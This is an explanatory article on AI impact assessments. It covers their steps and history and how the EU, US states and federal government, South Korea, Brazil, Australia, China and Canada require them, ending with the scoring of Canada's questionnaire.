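# AI impact assessments: how they are designed, how they handle risk, and what is known about their use

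## What an AI impact assessment is and where it came from

An AI impact assessment is a documented process in which an organisation works out how an AI system could affect people and decides what to do about it, usually before anyone uses the system. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written their own versions, which range from online questionnaires to processes that include meetings with the people concerned and a period for public comment. Many are voluntary, though Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights.

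*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the International Association for Impact Assessment, which says an assessment takes place "while there is still an opportunity to modify" a proposal or drop it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) defines an AI impact assessment as identifying a system's potential benefits, its risks, and mitigations for those risks.

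Suppose a city council buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiters read only the applications that score above 60. The company that developed the software is the provider, and the council that uses it is the deployer. A harm is damage that someone suffers, such as a qualified woman not getting an interview. An impact is the effect that the assessors record or measure. They might find that the software puts 30 of every 100 qualified women below the cut-off, compared with 18 of every 100 qualified men. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, makes the same distinction, with unequal error rates as the impact and unfair exclusion from the job as the harm. The measurement can miss part of the harm. For example, these figures leave out any woman who did not apply because she heard that software would judge her.

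A risk is a possible harm, usually described by its likelihood and severity. A mitigation is a measure that should make the harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards. Suppose the council tells its recruiters to also read a random tenth of the low-scoring applications. If they recognise every qualified applicant they read, they recover 3 of the 30 women and about 2 of the 18 men. The residual risk is then 27 in 100 for women and about 16 in 100 for men, so the gap narrows only from 12 percentage points to about 11.

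### The usual steps

Most AI impact assessments follow a similar process, though templates differ in order and detail. Stahl and colleagues derived a generic process from 38 guidance documents and warn that an organisation may skip or rearrange steps.

An AI impact assessment begins when an organisation plans to build or buy an AI system. Someone becomes responsible for the assessment and first screens the system, asking whether it will affect people enough to justify the work. In the generic process, the assessment ends if the answer is no. Stahl and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, since an organisation would have little reason to invest in a system that changed nothing.

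The next part of the assessment describes the system and its use. Microsoft's template is one real example, and *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, describes its sections. The first covers the system's stage of development, its purpose, its features and the places where customers may deploy it. The council's description has to include the cut-off of 60, because the same software would affect applicants quite differently if recruiters read every application and used the score only to sort them.

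The assessors then identify the people whom the system affects. Here they include applicants, recruiters, and residents who depend on the council hiring well. Stahl and colleagues recommend finding representatives who can legitimately speak for each group and consulting them at every later step. Microsoft's form has a space for the benefits and harms to each group, and another for the person who will oversee the system once it is running.

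To identify harms, the assessors have to look beyond the intended use. Microsoft's form includes prompts about misuse, unsupported uses, known limitations and the consequences of failure. For example, a council manager might start using the scores to decide promotions, a purpose they weren't designed for. Stahl and colleagues also recommend that the assessors choose their metrics at this stage, before collecting any data.

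Rating the risks usually means judging how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), which proposes a human rights assessment, divides severity into scope, scale and remediability, which roughly mean how many people the harm reaches, how grave it is and how far it can be put right. Some methods express the rating as a number and others as a word such as "medium". Stahl and colleagues caution that the grading "can be highly subjective".

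Mitigations may be technical, such as changing the training data, or organisational, such as staff training, human review or a route for complaints. The wording of the form matters here. Microsoft's form prompts the user to "describe initial ideas for mitigations", which a team can do without committing anyone to carry them out.

Finally, someone with authority approves the system, sends it back for changes or stops it. In the generic process, the organisation also publishes an appropriate part of the assessment and monitors the system. Until it withdraws the system, it repeats the assessment whenever the technology or the law changes or an unexpected consequence appears.

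### How it differs from audits and other checks

People often confuse impact assessments with algorithm audits, a complaint that Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, attribute to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK. An audit has the narrower purpose of finding out how a system works and whether its description is accurate. Three other procedures overlap with impact assessment, and each would involve examining the council's software in a different way.

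| Procedure | What it would examine in the hiring software |
| --- | --- |
| AI impact assessment | How the council's use of the scores could affect applicants and others, and what the council will do about it |
| Audit | Whether the software works as the provider describes, for example whether its error rates for men and women match the provider's figures |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | What risks applicants face from the handling of their personal data: what the council collects, why it needs it, who sees it and how long it keeps it |
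| Conformity assessment | Whether the product meets the legal requirements that apply to it, such as those on documentation |
| Test of a model's abilities | How well the underlying model performs a set task, such as picking out the qualifications in a CV |

The difference from a technical audit matters most when the software has no fault. Data & Society describes a "specification dilemma", in which an algorithmic system can cause harm either by making errors or by working exactly as specified. With facial recognition, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and accurate matching can discourage people from attending a protest. If the council's software were configured to reward unbroken employment, it could apply that rule perfectly and rank everyone who took years out to raise children lower. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, but an impact assessor should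 find the problem because they examine what happens to applicants.

In practice the procedures inform one another. An audit can supply the error rates that an impact assessor needs, and some guidance suggests including the AI assessment in the DPIA. But a good result in one is weak evidence about the others. For example, even if a model reads CVs without error, the council may have set its cut-off in the wrong place.

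### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the US Congress passed in December 1969, was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States. At a Senate hearing in April of that year, witnesses led by the political scientist Lynton Caldwell had urged Congress to add an "action-forcing" mechanism. The rival House bill had no such mechanism, but the final compromise kept it.

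Under the Act, a federal agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects must prepare a "detailed statement". The original wording, which GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* reproduces beside the current text, listed five subjects:

- the environmental impact of the action
- any harm that the agency could not avoid
- the alternatives
- the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity
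- any resources that the action would commit irreversibly

Agencies must also consult other agencies with relevant expertise and release the statement to the public. In 2023 Congress narrowed the effects that the statement must cover to "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

The Supreme Court held in 1980 that NEPA does not require an agency to choose the option that is better for the environment. In the 2025 case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as E&E News reported in *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. Much of the environmental impact statement's force has come from lawsuits. Opponents of a project could argue that the agency had prepared no statement or an inadequate one. ACUS notes that agencies frequently lost, and courts then halted the project until the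 agency complied. The 2025 ruling may make such lawsuits less effective because it requires courts to give agencies substantial deference, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) explains.

Supporters credit the statements with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. But Watkins and colleagues point to critical research, including Michael Goldman's 2005 book on how the World Bank used environmental assessment to "greenwash" exploitative projects.

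The format still spread to other fields. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) lists later versions for sentencing, privacy, human rights, data protection, police technology and surveillance. Private firms started using the format early because NEPA also covered projects that needed federal money or a federal permit. In Europe, privacy impact assessments led to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before high-risk processing of personal data. Companies including Facebook and Google commissioned human rights impact assessments of their own platforms and products.

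In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, proposed a version for software in public agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges the environmental, privacy and human rights models and an earlier proposal by Selbst for "Algorithmic Impact Statements" on predictive policing. Before an agency finally decides to use a system, it publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", discloses the systems it has or wants, assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities concerned, and plans how outside researchers will get access. The public comments on the results. Anyone who thinks the agency has concealed a system or assessed it badly can go to an oversight body and, if the agency still won't correct the problem, to court. The agency repeats the process on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

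Much of the proposal concerns ways an agency might escape scrutiny. It covers systems that agencies acquire without buying them, because the data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the platform less visible to the city council. Under the proposal, agencies would make vendors waive trade secrecy over information about testing and unequal effects. The definition of a system should be broad enough that a statistical model that rates teachers triggers an assessment, but not so broad that a spell-checker does. Assessors would also have to study the people around the software, such as the judges who interpret a risk score.

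Reisman and colleagues saw the public's role as the main difference from a DPIA. DPIAs apply to companies as well as public bodies, but organisations do not have to publish them, and the DPIA process has no built-in review by outside researchers. They warned that without oversight, an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They did not test their proposed procedure, so their suggestion that it might have led New Orleans to reject Palantir's system is a reasonable conjecture.

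### What the assessments are for

Selbst describes two aims that recur in this literature. The first is to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects early, while it is still easy to change. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that outsiders can hold them to account and lawmakers can learn from the record.

Writers disagree about which aim an assessment can realistically serve. Stahl and colleagues favour the first aim and regard assessments mainly as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. Selbst is more sceptical. He argues that firms will shape the process because they hold the expertise, so assessment will improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation beyond compliance. He thinks the record is worth having whatever the firm's motives, because the public has no other way to get the information. His argument is based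 on how institutions tend to behave, not on measured results.

The second aim also requires someone to read the record. Watkins and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship between an actor, who gives an account of a system's impact, and a forum, which evaluates the account and can propose changes. The relationship also includes criteria for judging the account and consequences that follow. Whether such forums do their job is an empirical question, but even a diligent forum can do little with a vague account.

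Suppose the council's completed form contains the entry "risk of bias: medium". A reader could not tell whether this refers to the gap between men and women, a gap between age groups, or a general feeling in a meeting. The entry also sets no acceptable level and names nobody who must act. It would apply equally well before and after the recruiters began reading their random tenth, so a reader could not tell whether the mitigation had achieved anything. The entry does little to prompt reflection, and it contains nothing an outsider could check.

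A more useful entry is easy to write for an invented case. The council could compare the shares of qualified women and men below the cut-off every three months, accept a difference of up to five points, and require its head of recruitment to suspend the scores within a week if the difference is larger. Doing this for real systems and for the full range of risks is much harder. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on more than ten years of audits by the firm Eticas, sets out a procedure for taking a named risk through to "a tested, graded result". Eticas has an interest in showing that such work is possible, but others can try to repeat its procedure. The council would learn from such a grade how its software performed, but it would still have to decide how large a gap to accept and which official had to act if the gap was larger.

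## What laws and government rules require

A law could set the largest gap the council may accept and name the official who has to act. Most existing laws and government rules instead specify which organisations must carry out an assessment, what triggers the duty, when the assessment takes place, what it contains and who sees it. They give much less guidance on what should happen after a bad result.

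### The European Union

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. It applies only to high-risk systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, school admissions, welfare benefits, policing and border control. It does not cover the Act's other group of high-risk systems, which is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. It also leaves out Annex III systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.

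Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must assess any other system in that group. Every deployer, public or private, must assess systems used to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. So the council has to assess its hiring software, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software with the same cut-off does not. The Act doesn't define "private entities providing public services". Its recitals mention education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, so it is unclear whether a private bus company, for example, would be covered.

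The assessment has six required parts, which appear in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with the purpose that the provider intended
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the categories of people and groups that its use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information that the provider supplies
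- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its procedure for complaints

Because of the word "specific" in the fourth item, an entry such as "risk of bias: medium" would arguably fail to meet it. But the article does not specify how detailed the description of a risk has to be, and it does not require the deployer to rate the risk. Elsewhere the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Article 27 gives no method for estimating or combining them.

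The last item is also narrow, covering only what the deployer will do after a harm has happened. Apart from human oversight, the list does not expressly require any measure that would make the harm less likely. This may be why ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to emphasize that FRIAs exist mainly to prevent violations. The network also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights and benchmarks to come from human rights standards.

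A deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA for a similar case, or on an assessment by the provider. This is sensible for a council that buys the same software as its neighbour, but riskier if the neighbour used the scores only to sort applications, without a cut-off. If any of the six elements changes, the deployer must update the information.

#### Who sees a FRIA and what can follow

After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks AI systems under the Act) and submits a completed template. The article does not require the deployer to wait for a reply. It contains one exemption, for systems that an authority has allowed onto the market without the usual conformity check for exceptional reasons such as public security.

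Private deployers do not have to publish anything, but public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section and omit the summary, so the public will learn least about some of the uses with the most serious consequences.

Under Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This comes closer to an accountability forum than notification alone does, but a body has to know the documents exist before it can ask for them.

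Article 27 does not forbid a deployer from using a system after a bad assessment result. The council could record the 12-point gap between women and men, describe its complaints procedure, submit the form and start using the software. Other provisions might then stop it. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and tell the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. Equality law also applies, whatever the FRIA contains.

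Under the GDPR, if a DPIA shows that processing would carry a high risk and the organisation cannot reduce that risk sufficiently, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority can ban the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no equivalent step.

Member states generally set the penalty for skipping a FRIA. Article 99(4) of the Act lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the FRIA duty in Article 27 is not among them. Member states also decide how far public authorities can be fined. The rules differ for certain systems that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises directly, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can fine that company, or a deployer in the same corporate group, for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

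#### Changes made in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in two ways that affect FRIAs. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The first change delays the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The new start date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Article 27 covers only Annex III systems, so the FRIA requirement will apply from 2 December 2027.

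The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. If the council starts using its software in 2027, it could reach 2030 without a FRIA, and it would then be too late to carry one out before first use. The amendment's recitals extend the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A bank that adopts an unchanged 2026 credit-scoring product in 2029 may therefore never have to carry out a FRIA, though the recital is mostly about sales by providers and a regulator could read it more narrowly.

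The second change lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. The original article said that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met one of the duties. The change avoids describing the same system twice, but it also makes it easier to fill a FRIA with material about data handling instead of analysing effects on people, such as who fails to get an interview. Whether this happens will depend largely on whether authorities send such documents back.

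The AI Office must also supply a questionnaire for deployers, including an automated version. Only a draft exists so far. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, opened a consultation that runs until 15 January 2027. The draft, which the office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, follows the order of the six parts in Article 27. A draft explanatory notice explains which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

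Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, so its questions could supply some of the detail that the article lacks. In the meantime, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out one method for people seeking EU research funding. The note is not official EU guidance.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state in May 2024, and impact assessments were among its central duties. The law concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and education. A deployer had to assess such a system when it introduced it, at least once a year afterwards, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The document had to describe:

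- the system's purpose, context and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against it
- the data that went in and the outputs that came out
- the metrics the deployer used to judge performance, and the system's known limitations
- the arrangements for informing people and for monitoring the system after launch

Small deployers were exempt from the duty if they met certain conditions. The attorney general could demand to see an assessment, and a deployer that discovered discrimination had to report it.

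No organisation ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI law. At a special session in August 2025, legislators moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. xAI argued that parts of it violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and a federal court made that an order on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

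The new law drops the impact assessment, along with the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the requirement for a risk management programme and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The law, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), applies when automated decision-making technology "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a job, loan, insurance policy or similar opportunity, for example by ranking candidates. A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. They can then ask the deployer to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn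 the decision and must not simply defer to the software.

Developers and deployers must keep records of compliance for at least three years. Developers must also give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and known harmful uses, so some of the material for an impact assessment will still exist. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the office must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if it thinks the violation can be fixed.

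Supporters of the change mainly cited cost. Polis had signed the 2024 law while warning of a "complex compliance regime", and set up a working group to revise it. Industry groups called the law overly complex and burdensome. The replacement passed by a large bipartisan majority. One of its sponsors, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected to removing safety and testing requirements that it considers important. It also pointed out that many of the industries likely to use the technology are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue under the new law.

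Both sides were predicting, and because the 2024 duties never applied, there are no compliance costs or assessments to examine. But the two laws would work very differently for a rejected applicant. Suppose a Colorado employer used the council's software. Under the new law, a qualified woman whom the software put below the cut-off could find out that it had affected the decision and ask a person to look again. That could get her an interview, which an impact assessment alone would not. But she could not find out how much more often the software rejected qualified women than qualified men, and the new law would not require the employer to calculate this. Ordinary discrimination law still gives the employer a reason to check, and the new law divides liability in discrimination cases between developer and deployer according to fault.

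SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI might seek an injunction against it too, but EPIC thought the repeal might have left the company with little to challenge.

### California

California, by contrast, regulates businesses, through its privacy law. The state's privacy agency finished writing regulations on risk assessments in 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses that the California Consumer Privacy Act covers, which are for-profit companies above certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal data they handle. They do not apply to public bodies such as city councils.

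A business must carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about a person, which includes decisions on employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. The technology counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so this requirement might not apply if recruiters read every application and treated a score as one factor among many. A business must also carry out a risk assessment before certain other kinds of processing, some of which need not involve AI. These include selling personal data, processing sensitive data, inferring traits such as an employee's performance from systematic observation, and training certain systems on personal data.

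The regulations require a business to state the specific purpose of the processing, and a phrase like "to improve our services" is too general. The business must also record what data it will use and the minimum it needs, how long it will keep the data, and roughly how many people the processing affects. For automated decisions, it must record the system's logic, assumptions and outputs. The assessment must describe the benefits of the processing, the safeguards, and the negative effects on privacy, which can include discrimination and economic harm as well as exposure of personal data. It must also name the people who reviewed or approved it, including someone with the authority to decide whether the processing goes ahead.

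A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. It has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before the regulations took effect. From April 2028, it must send the agency a yearly summary that includes the number of assessments and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must supply within 30 days, but the public has no right to see them.

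An earlier draft prohibited a business from going ahead with processing if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. In the final version, restricting or prohibiting such processing is the "goal" of the assessment. This leaves more room for judgment, so a business could decide on doubtful grounds that the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency would then have to show that the assessment was inadequate, with no clear rule on the outcome to rely on.

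### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for the US federal government's own use of AI. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept the requirement for impact assessments. The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

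An agency must complete the assessment before deployment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model, the potential effects on the public, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must also review it, and a responsible official must accept the remaining risk. Article 27 does not require either step. In the council's case, a named person would have to sign to accept the gap that remained after the recruiters began reading their random tenth.

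The assessment is one of several minimum practices, along with testing, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these in place, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies publish summaries of these waivers and annual lists of their AI uses, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

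M-25-21 has a firmer consequence than most regimes for failing to do an assessment, since the agency must stop using the AI. But if the agency does the assessment and finds a large risk, an official can accept that risk.

### South Korea, Brazil, Australia and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has the weakest assessment requirement of any enacted law considered here. Under Article 35, a business that provides a product or service using high-impact AI "shall endeavour" to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. High-impact AI includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, healthcare and some public services. The enforcement decree sets out what an assessment should cover, including the people and rights at stake, the indicators, how results are calculated, and measures for preventing or repairing harm. Article 35 carries no fine, but public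 bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. This could give companies that sell to the government a strong incentive to do assessments, but other companies almost none.

Brazil's general AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, would create a firmer duty. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The Senate's text requires an "algorithmic impact assessment" of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. It defines the assessment as an analysis of a system's effects on fundamental rights, together with measures to prevent, reduce and reverse the negative effects and strengthen the positive ones. Developers and deployers would share the duty according to their roles, carrying out the assessment before the system reached the market and updating it throughout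 the system's life. The conclusions would be public, apart from trade secrets, which would make the Brazilian assessments more visible than most FRIAs by private companies.

Australia has no equivalent law for companies. In 2024 the federal government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws instead. Federal agencies, however, must assess some uses of AI under version 2.0 of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect on 15 December 2025 with staggered deadlines. The policy sets criteria for which uses need assessment, such as those that could materially influence an administrative decision or cause more than insignificant harm. The government's assessment tool begins with a short set of questions in which officials rate the likelihood and consequence of each risk, and a risk matrix combines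 the two into a rating. The assessment can end there if the rating is low, while a high rating leads to senior oversight and a report to the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy.

China's broadest assessment duty is in its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Article 55 requires an assessment before an organisation uses personal information for automated decision-making, handles sensitive data, or sends personal data abroad. Under Article 56, the assessor must consider whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing affects individuals, and whether the protective measures are effective and proportionate to the risk. The organisation must keep the report for at least three years but has no general duty to publish it.

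China's 2023 measures require a separate security assessment, largely about content, for chatbots and other generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document for these assessments, TC260-003, describes a test in which at least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must be acceptable. This is a rare example of a number that a system has to reach. But the prohibited content includes material that the government regards as a threat to state power or national unity, as well as discrimination, so passing the test is weak evidence that the service is safe for the people who use it or are affected by it.

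### The regimes compared

The table includes Colorado's 2024 law because its successor has no assessment to compare.

| Regime | Who must assess | Trigger | When | Main contents | Who sees it | After a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and any deployer for credit scoring or life and health insurance | Use of an Annex III high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure | Before first use; update when facts change | Use, people affected, specific risks, oversight, response to harm | Market surveillance authority; public summary from most public authorities | No outcome set in Article 27; other articles may require suspension |
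| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Most deployers | High-risk AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar | At deployment, yearly, and after major changes | Purpose, discrimination risks, data, metrics, monitoring | Attorney general on request | Report any discrimination found |
| California | Businesses above certain thresholds | Listed uses of personal data, including significant automated decisions | Before processing; review every three years | Purpose, data, logic, benefits, harms, safeguards | Agency gets summaries, and full reports on request | Stated goal of stopping processing whose risks outweigh its benefits |
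| US federal, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | High-impact AI | Before deployment, then on a schedule | Purpose, data quality, effects, costs, independent review | Officials inside the agency | An official may accept the risk |
| South Korea | Businesses, as a duty to endeavour | High-impact AI products and services | Before supply | People and rights affected, indicators, prevention and repair | No general duty to publish | No outcome set |
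| Brazil (Senate's bill) | Developers and deployers | High-risk AI | Before market entry and throughout use | Effects on rights, and measures to prevent or reverse them | Public, apart from trade secrets | Measures to reduce or reverse the harm |
| Australia | Federal agencies | Uses that meet set criteria | Around the planning and deployment of a use | Rated risks, then a fuller assessment | The agency; high-risk uses go to the Digital Transformation Agency | Senior oversight |
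| China, personal information law | Organisations that handle personal information | Automated decisions, sensitive data, transfers abroad | Before processing | Necessity, effects on individuals, adequacy of protection | Kept on file for three years | Protection must match the risk |

### How much the rules leave to the assessor

Few of these texts prescribe a way of rating risk. Australia's tool provides a matrix, and Canada's federal questionnaire gives each answer a fixed number of points. Under South Korea's decree, an assessment should include indicators and a method of calculation, but the business chooses them. Article 27, the Colorado law of 2024, the Californian regulations and M-25-21 set headings under which the assessor describes risks, but they do not impose a scale. Two careful teams could therefore rate the same system differently while both following the rules.

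Even fewer define an unacceptable level of harm to people. The EU AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, but deployers identify these from a separate list, not by carrying out a FRIA. California's test compares risks with benefits but gives no common unit for measuring them. In an Australian-style matrix, a "high" rating changes who supervises the project but does not necessarily end it.

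A reasonable argument for leaving the level open is that a single figure would have to cover exam marking, loan pricing and police work, where errors harm people in very different ways. People can also be too easily reassured by a number. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, under which they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The council's software puts 70 of every 100 qualified women above the cut-off and 82 of every 100 qualified men. The ratio is about 85%, so the council would find no problem if it applied that rule to its qualified applicants, even though 30 of every 100 qualified women miss out on interviews, compared with 18 of every 100 qualified men.

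But the four-fifths rule at least gave outsiders a figure they could calculate and dispute. Article 27 currently contains no such figure, so the council can describe a 12-point gap accurately without deciding whether it is too large. If it does decide, it chooses its own limit, which the market surveillance authority cannot check against the article.

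## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a risk level

Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire that gives points for answers and converts the total into one of four risk levels. The level determines some of the department's duties, such as whether a person has to make the final decision. The AIA doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap between women and men, but an outsider who has a department's answers can recalculate its level.

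The duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The directive applies to administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or refusing a benefit. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including simple if-then rules as well as neural networks. A department completes the AIA when it starts designing a system and again before putting the system into use, and publishes the second version.

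### The questions and their points

The Treasury Board of Canada is the committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, and its secretariat runs the AIA. The secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
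| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, effects on people with disabilities, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it, who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy, whether staff can explain the outputs |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The field, such as health, immigration or employment |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
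| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, number of sources |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted and what concerns they raised |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

Most scored questions offer yes or no, or a short scale. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which gives the wording after the latest review, lists four options for whether a decision's effects are reversible, from "reversible" to "irreversible". The software assigns each option a number of points. In an example from the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, the tool's public code repository, "yes" is worth 3 points and "no" 0.

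*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that officials choose these numbers by judging how important a question is compared with the others. Kaye wrote it for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, after interviewing two members of the team. The points therefore reflect officials' judgment of what makes a system risky, not estimates from records of systems that went wrong.

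The data questions carry slightly more points in total than the impact questions, 55 against 52, despite being fewer. The maximum averages 3.4 points for a data question and 2.6 for an impact question. This extra weight is partly justified, because unrepresentative data can lead to discrimination and a leak of personal information is itself a harm. But the data area also includes questions about whether the system takes input from a network-connected device and whether it connects to other IT systems, and neither answer is much evidence of how the system will affect people.

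The AIA also differs from the usual way of rating risk because it doesn't ask how likely each harm is. It adds up points for how severe, lasting and reversible the effects could be and for features such as trade secrecy. A score of 53% is a share of the available points, not a probability, and a system that scores 60% is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30%.

### From points to duties

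The tool adds the risk points to get the raw impact score, and separately adds the mitigation points. If the mitigation points reach at least 80% of their maximum, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score to get the final score. Otherwise, the final score equals the raw score. The tool then divides the final score by 169 and uses the result to assign the risk level.

The table combines these levels with the main duties in the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

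| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
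| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General explanation online | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal |
| Analysis of effects by gender, age, disability and similar factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
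| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Plan for when the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

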